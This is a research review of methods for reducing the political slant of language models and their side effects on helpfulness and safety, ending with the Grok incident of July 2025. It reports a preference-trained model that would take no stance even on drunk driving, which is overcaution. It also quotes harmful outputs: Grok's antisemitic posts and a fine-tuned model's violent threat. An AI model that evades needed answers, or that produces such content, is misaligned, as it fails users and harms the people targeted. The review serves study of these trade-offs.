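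A developer trying to reduce a model's slant should therefore run the same pairs and the same factual questions before and after the change. If the new version makes more false claims or demeans more people, the change is not an improvement, even if the political gap is smaller.

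## Which methods reduce the slant, and what do they cost?

Developers can reduce the slant at any stage, from choosing the pretraining text to writing the instructions an assistant receives before each conversation. Training on a few thousand examples can greatly shift a small model's slant. The side effect researchers have measured most often is lost helpfulness, because the easiest way for a model to look balanced is to hedge. Few have checked whether a less slanted model is also more harmful. The most thorough check is *From Constitutions to Control* (Gaebler, Isley and colleagues, 2026), which moved three models left and right and found that their harmfulness stayed roughly the same.

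### Rebalancing the training text

A developer can remove left-leaning documents from the pretraining text or repeat right-leaning ones. By Ceron and colleagues' counts, equalising the two sides in OLMo 3's main pretraining text would require dropping about 43% of the left-leaning documents, or using each right-leaning document about 1.8 times on average. Either change would affect less than 2% of the text.

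Balancing the pretraining data might well reduce the slant, judging by the effect of swapping Wikipedia for Grokipedia in an experiment by Elbouanani and colleagues. But they made that swap at the end of training, so to test the idea properly, a developer would have to repeat pretraining, the most expensive stage.

Dropping documents could also make the model less accurate. If the labelling model marks an accurate article about climate change as left-leaning, the developer removes facts along with opinions. Safety skills such as detecting hate speech could change too, since Feng and colleagues trained partisan versions of RoBERTa that differed in which hate speech they detected.

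Rebalancing does not reduce slant that enters later, for instance through example answers that other assistants wrote. It would also work slowly if the slant follows from harm avoidance. Caring language would still appear mostly beside left-wing positions, so the developer would need more conservative writing about care and harm, which is harder to collect than conservative writing in general.

When Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, it blamed the left lean of language models on the text available online. It said that Llama 4 gave strongly slanted answers about half as often as Llama 3.3. That figure comes from Meta's own test, and Stray and colleagues describe AI companies' neutrality tests as proprietary and opaque. In their survey, liberals still approved more of Llama 4 Maverick's default answers. A model can halve its strongly slanted answers and still lean left, so the two results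 are compatible. Neither shows whether the reduction came from changes to the training text or to the tuning.

### Changing the example answers

The clearest evidence of how easily tuning moves a model comes from *PoliTune*, in which Agiza, Mostagir and Reda (2024) created a slant on purpose. They collected posts from the conservative platform Truth Social and from left-wing Reddit forums, then used a large Llama model to filter the posts and write an instruction for each one to answer. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B on either 9,000 right-leaning or 11,000 left-leaning examples. The models moved towards the chosen side, both on the Political Compass Test and in GPT-4's ratings of their answers to questions about politicians and ideology.

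Smaller sets of 2,800 right-leaning and 2,300 left-leaning preference pairs also worked. The left-leaning set has about 0.1% as many pairs as OLMo 3's supervised fine-tuning data has prompts, although PoliTune used only partisan examples at that stage. The training ran on a single graphics processor. Training on posts without instructions was much less effective, which suggests that a model's stances depend more on examples of an assistant expressing them than on ordinary text that expresses them.

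According to Phan and colleagues' summary, Rozado's deliberately left-wing and right-wing models show that light supervised fine-tuning can put a model anywhere on the political spectrum. A developer could presumably use the same technique to bring a left-leaning assistant back to the centre, but a few thousand carelessly chosen examples could also undo the correction.

PoliTune shows that the training examples can damage both a model's style and its reasoning. Models trained directly on social media posts wrote like social media users. When asked whether controlling inflation matters more than controlling unemployment, one version replied, "i strongly agree. unemployment is a sign of a bad economy," which is a reason to disagree.

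Machine-written pairs produced more coherent text, but some of them could teach bad habits. In one pair, the prompt is about how the model checks its sources on geopolitical history. The preferred answer relies on think tanks that "share my values" and on Fox News and Breitbart, while the rejected answer cross-checks several news outlets, academic journals and fact-checking sites. A model trained on such pairs might become less careful with evidence as well as more conservative, but Agiza and colleagues did not test whether it became less careful.

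#### Learning from politicians' own words

A developer can also train a model to represent every side accurately instead of giving it one moderate voice. Stammbach, Widmer and colleagues tried this in *Aligning Large Language Models with Diverse Political Viewpoints* (2024), using about 100,000 comments that candidates for the Swiss parliament had written for smartvote, a voting-advice website. Each training prompt named a party, a language and a policy question. The preferred answer was a comment by a candidate from that party, and the rejected answer was a comment by a candidate from another party. They used ORPO, an algorithm that combines supervised fine-tuning with preference training, so the model learns to imitate the preferred answer and becomes less likely to give the rejected one in a single step.

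Before this training, assistants gave nearly the same answer whichever party they were asked to represent. When asked whether the state should do more for equal educational opportunities, ChatGPT answered yes for all four governing parties, including the right-wing SVP. After training, Llama 3 8B answered for the SVP that promoting low-achieving pupils is not the solution. Across all questions, Llama's answers for different parties had a wording overlap of 0.24, about half of ChatGPT's, on a scale where 1 means identical vocabulary.

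Human annotators preferred the trained model's comments about 60% of the time. The model also won about 60% of the 35 comparisons decided by accuracy, but only 44% of the 27 decided by nuance. These last two figures are rough because the samples are small. Still, the loss of nuance is plausible, because politicians' comments on a voting website are short and one-sided. Stammbach and colleagues suggest using a second model to combine the parties' answers into a balanced overview.

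They measured how faithful the answers were to the parties, but not whether the answers were safe. Faithfulness could be a risk, since a model trained to speak for a party whose candidates demean immigrants may learn to do the same.

Bhatia and colleagues found in *Value Drifts* that example answers set most of an assistant's stances. If so, changing those examples should reduce the slant more than hiring different raters, who can only choose between the answers they are shown.

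### Rewarding balance

The simplest way to reward balance is to prefer whichever answer takes no side. *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization* (2026) tried this on requests for personal advice. The researchers generated ten answers to each prompt, five of them with an added instruction to be neutral. GPT-5 mini labelled the answers, and DPO trained the model to prefer the neutral ones. The trained model's answers were neutral 45% of the time on one set of prompts and 96% on another. The paper also reports extremely undesirable behaviour, because the model had learned never to take a stance, even though some questions, such as whether to drive home drunk, need a clear no.

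Phan and colleagues designed their political consistency training to avoid this. They trained Qwen3 14B by reinforcement learning on about 1,000 prompts. Half were questions about how good or bad a particular policy or figure is, and the model received a higher reward for answering directly. The other half were just requests to "Tell me about" a topic. For these, an AI judge compared the model's answer with two prepared answers, one with a subtle left-wing spin and one with a subtle right-wing spin, and the reward was highest for an answer midway between them.

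On the open-ended prompts, the reward is the balance points multiplied by the helpfulness points:

| Answer | Balance points | Helpfulness points | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced and substantive | 4 | 3 | 12 |
| Slightly slanted but substantive | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| Balanced but evasive | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| Strongly slanted but substantive | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Useless | Any | 0 | 0 |

An evasive answer therefore earns less than a useful one with a slight slant, so the model gains little by hedging.

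The researchers then tested the model on matched requests about 50 pairs of subjects, such as Barack Obama and Ronald Reagan. Its score for framing both subjects the same way rose from 21% to 62%, and its helpfulness score rose from 52% to 95%. Both new scores were higher than those of any commercial model in the comparison. The result held with four AI judges. The model's score on Anthropic's even-handedness test also rose, from 82% to 98%.

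The model's opinions changed less. Phan and colleagues also asked it which of two policies it would prefer and placed it on a scale where Joe Biden scores −9.4 and Donald Trump +9.7. The model moved from −8.1 to −5.0, so it still leaned clearly left after learning to treat the two sides' requests almost equally. Unequal treatment and left-wing stances evidently have to be corrected separately.

The training could have made the model more harmful. Its reward penalised refusals heavily, and the model's refusal rate on the even-handedness test fell from 4% to zero. That is an improvement if every request deserved an answer, but a model that learns never to refuse political requests might also become more likely to help with dangerous ones. Phan and colleagues tested political balance in several ways, as well as how equally the model values the lives of different groups, but they did not test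 its factual accuracy or its responses to dangerous requests.

The method also depends on which model writes the two slanted answers. When GPT-5.5 wrote them, 55% of the pairs were indistinguishable or only faintly different, so the researchers used Gemini 3.1 Pro instead. If a model slants one side's answer less than the other's, the midpoint between them shifts, and training teaches the wrong idea of balance.

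### Changing the weight of written principles

Companies' written principles cover many things at once, so an overall preference for one answer over another doesn't show which principle accounts for it. Gaebler and colleagues separated the principles so they could change one at a time. They had Claude Opus 4.7 turn Anthropic's constitution into 329 scoring criteria, including overstating certainty and facilitating harm. Liberal and conservative arguments each had their own criterion. Their experiments used the 89 that mattered most for their prompts.

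Each model they trained first scored a set of candidate answers on every criterion and ranked the answers according to the constitution. From these rankings, the researchers estimated how much weight each criterion carried. To move the model right, they raised the weight on conservative arguments and lowered the weight on liberal arguments by the same amount:

new reward = original reward + (w / 2) × (conservative score − liberal score)

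Here w sets the strength of the change (the paper also scales it to the spread of the rewards). The researchers picked the highest-scoring candidate for each prompt and fine-tuned the model on the winners. An invented question about gun control with three candidate answers shows the effect:

| Candidate | Liberal score | Conservative score | Reward at w = 0 | At w = 0.75 | At w = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
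| Mostly for gun control | 3 | 1 | **2.0** | 1.25 | 0.5 |
| Both sides equally | 2 | 2 | 1.5 | **1.5** | 1.5 |
| Mostly against gun control | 1 | 3 | 0.5 | 1.25 | **2.0** |

The original weights favour the liberal answer. A moderate change to them produces the balanced one, and a larger change overshoots. A developer would have to find the right amount of change by testing, and it could differ between issues.

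In the real experiment, Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3 14B and GPT-OSS 20B all became more conservative as w increased, including on topics left out of training. The models covered about as wide a political range as existing commercial and open models. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna rated each answer's political lean by estimating whether liberal or conservative Americans would like it more.

#### What happened to harmfulness

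Gaebler and colleagues also gave the models harmful requests and measured how much the answers would help someone do harm. Changing the political weights had little effect on this, even in the versions that moved right, which suggests that a model doesn't need a left lean to be harmless.

They also tried the reverse, rewarding helpfulness more strongly. The models then helped more with harmful requests, and some became more liberal, especially Gemma when its weights strongly favoured conservative arguments. The prosocial explanation of the slant predicts the opposite, since a less careful model should move right. However, one of the four helpfulness criteria rewards "care grounded in the user's situation". Perhaps caring language moved these models left while they became less cautious about dangerous requests. That would fit the earlier suggestion that sympathy, unlike harm prevention, has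 left-wing associations.

The training data for each version included answers to both harmful and political requests, and the political weights would rarely have affected which answers to the harmful requests were selected. The experiment therefore shows that a developer can change a model's politics while keeping it equally safe, but not that political training alone would leave safety unchanged. The researchers trained only one model per setting and selected from fixed sets of answers. They warn that reinforcement learning, which optimises harder, might have side effects that this method avoids.

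Scores for general knowledge and instruction-following stayed broadly stable, though some of the fine-tuned models did worse than the originals. Each test had only 200 questions. If a model answers 75% correctly, the standard error is about 3 percentage points, so a small loss could go unnoticed. A general knowledge test is also weak evidence of whether a model has become less accurate on facts that one party disputes.

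If the slant comes from how a company defines harm, changing its principles addresses the cause directly. For example, a company that values protecting vulnerable groups could give more weight to treating individuals equally, without rewarding conservative arguments. Gaebler and colleagues didn't try this, but their method would allow it.

### Editing the model's internal activity

Steering can also reduce political slant by pushing a model's hidden states towards neutral as it generates text. *Steering Towards Fairness* (2025) applied this method to the economic and social axes of political opinion.

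A direction learned in one language may not work in another. Nadeem, Seth and colleagues (2026), in *Bias Beyond Borders*, therefore aligned the directions for different languages with the English one before steering. They also varied the strength of the push according to how certain the model was about its next word:

strength = maximum strength × (1 − uncertainty)

Uncertainty runs from 0, when the model assigns all the probability to one next word, to 1, when every word is equally likely. The method applies 80% of the maximum correction at an uncertainty of 0.2 and 10% at 0.9. This is meant to correct confident, slanted answers without disturbing uncertain ones.

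Nadeem and colleagues report a substantial reduction in slant with little loss of quality in one Mistral and one DeepSeek model, each with 7 billion parameters. The DeepSeek model responded more strongly. But they measured slant with the Political Compass Test, and their quality score is based only on length, coherence and variety of vocabulary, so a fluent answer denying climate change could get the top score.

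Steering can also have unpredictable effects. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025) cites several studies in which the effects varied greatly between behaviours and were sometimes the opposite of what the researchers wanted. In Siu and colleagues' experiments, steering for safety moved models' politics in either direction. Steering against a political slant could presumably affect safety just as unpredictably.

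A more precise edit might reduce the side effects. *Understanding and Mitigating Political Stance Cross-topic Generalization in Large Language Models* (2025) fine-tuned four models on six political topics and looked for the neurons whose activity changed most. It found some neurons involved in politics generally and others involved in only one topic. If the distinction is reliable, a developer could correct a model's answers on immigration without changing its answers on taxes.

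Steering acts on a model's internal associations, which is an advantage over teaching the model to sound balanced. Tam found that tuning Llama 3.1 8B for balanced prose left its partisan direction intact. But steering counteracts that direction only while it is being applied, so the associations remain in the model.

### Instructions at the time of use

Telling a model to be neutral is the easiest method. In the study by Westwood, Grimmer and Hall, people found answers less biased and of higher quality when the model had been asked to take a neutral stance. According to Harrison, people also trusted these answers more and were more willing to use the model. The neutral answers contained more words such as "complex", "careful" and "balance".

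People might still prefer an assistant that agrees with them, but the difference seems small. In the survey by Stray and colleagues, people's approval of GPT-5.4's balanced answers was less than 10% lower than their approval of answers that took their side.

An AI judge found a larger drop in helpfulness for Claude Opus 4.7. Phan and colleagues gave the model the even-handedness instructions that Anthropic uses on its website and repeated their matched requests. Claude's score for equal framing rose from 39% to 51%, but its helpfulness score fell from 64% to 52%, so the average of the two hardly changed.

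The studies used different kinds of request, which may explain why readers saw an improvement while the AI judge's results showed a trade-off. Westwood and colleagues asked open policy questions, such as whether to keep the death penalty, where covering both sides is useful. Many of Phan and colleagues' prompts ask for one side, such as an argument that gun control is good, and a user who asks for that doesn't want half the answer to argue the opposite. An instruction to be even-handed would probably work better if it told the model to distinguish these cases.

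Instructions can also protect a model from users who try to make it partisan. *Inference-Time Mitigation of Adversarial Political Bias in Large Language Models* (Panchagnula, Coburn and Dietrich, 2026) used prompts designed to slant summaries of legislative videos. When the models repeatedly corrected their own summaries, the average neutrality rating rose from 2.14 to 4.56. This removed a slant that the prompts had introduced, and a model's usual slant may be harder for it to detect.

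Hall warns that neutral answers can favour the status quo, and that some matters of fact or principle should take priority over appearing unbiased. Developers can't identify those matters from readers' approval.

### Grok in July 2025

xAI's changes to Grok are the best-known example of new instructions going wrong. Over the July 4 weekend, the company updated Grok's public instructions, telling it to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect" (Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, describes the change). The claims were supposed to be well supported. Fortune (2025) reported another new instruction, to "assume subjective viewpoints sourced from the media are biased", and an apparent tilt to the right.

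Grok then posted antisemitic comments on X and invoked Hitler. xAI blamed a separate code update on July 7, which it said had accidentally added outdated instructions, according to a statement quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*. These included a line that Grok was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct", as eWeek reported, and directions to match the tone and language of users' posts. The update was live for 16 hours before xAI temporarily disabled the chatbot.

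xAI removed the outdated instructions, restructured the system and published the new prompt. It also took the permission to be politically incorrect out of Grok 3's instructions. The Decoder found the same permission in the instructions for the newer Grok 4, and BusinessGhana's *xAI says it has fixed Grok 4's problematic responses* reports that xAI later removed it there too. The assumption that media viewpoints are biased stayed.

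The case shows that instructions alone can make an assistant much more harmful within hours. According to Wccftech, xAI said the cause was "independent of the underlying language model". If so, the model could already write such posts, and its earlier instructions or default behavior had prevented it.

The xAI incident doesn't show that reducing a left-wing slant makes an assistant harmful. xAI changed several instructions within a few days, and the one about matching users' tone could have caused much of the damage without any political shift. On a platform where some users post extremist material, a bot that mirrors them will post it too. xAI's explanation is also hard to check from outside, and the company had an interest in blaming a mistake rather than a deliberate policy.

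Researchers could run a controlled version of the incident inexpensively. They could show one model the same posts under each instruction separately, and then under a left-wing counterpart, such as permission to offend conservatives. If only the tone-matching instruction produced hate speech, the political instructions would not be to blame. Without that comparison, the incident shows that a clumsy correction can do serious harm, but it can't be used to estimate the harm from a careful one.

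### Who measured slant and safety together?

Most of these studies measured slant and some form of quality. Only Gaebler and colleagues also tested harmful requests.

| Study | Method | Helpfulness or quality | Accuracy | Harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agiza and colleagues | Partisan examples and preference pairs | A few sample answers | No | No |
| Stammbach and colleagues | Politicians' comments | Human preference | Only of party positions | No |
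| Phan and colleagues | Reward for consistency | Yes | No | No |
| Gaebler and colleagues | Reweighted principles | Yes | General knowledge | Yes |
| Nadeem and colleagues | Steering | Fluency and variety | No | No |
| Westwood and colleagues | Neutral instruction | Readers' ratings | No | No |

Even if a study tested safety before and after reducing the slant, its results could be misleading, because fine-tuning on harmless data can itself make a model less safe. *Alleviating the Fear of Losing Alignment in LLM Fine-tuning* (2025) reports that fine-tuning without any harmful examples raised the rate of harmful answers from 11.7% to 21.3% in Mistral 7B and from 2.4% to 4.7% in Qwen 7B.

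A trial that avoided this problem would start with three copies of an assistant that already leans left. It would leave the first unchanged, train the second on politically balanced answers, and train the third on the same number of answers about cooking or travel, written in the same style. If harmful answers rose to 4.7% in both trained copies, the political content would have added no further harmful answers. If they rose to 8% in the second copy and 4.7% in the third, the balanced political content would account for the 3.3-point difference.

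The trial should also include what Gaebler and colleagues left out: ratings by readers from both parties, accuracy on disputed facts, and a version trained by reinforcement learning, because that is how many commercial assistants get their final behaviour.

Counting refusals alone would miss some harm. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) found that GPT-4o mini still refused many harmful requests after ordinary fine-tuning, but could be more toxic when it did answer. A version tuned on Dolly, a general instruction dataset, wrote, "I'm going to kill you if you vote in the election."
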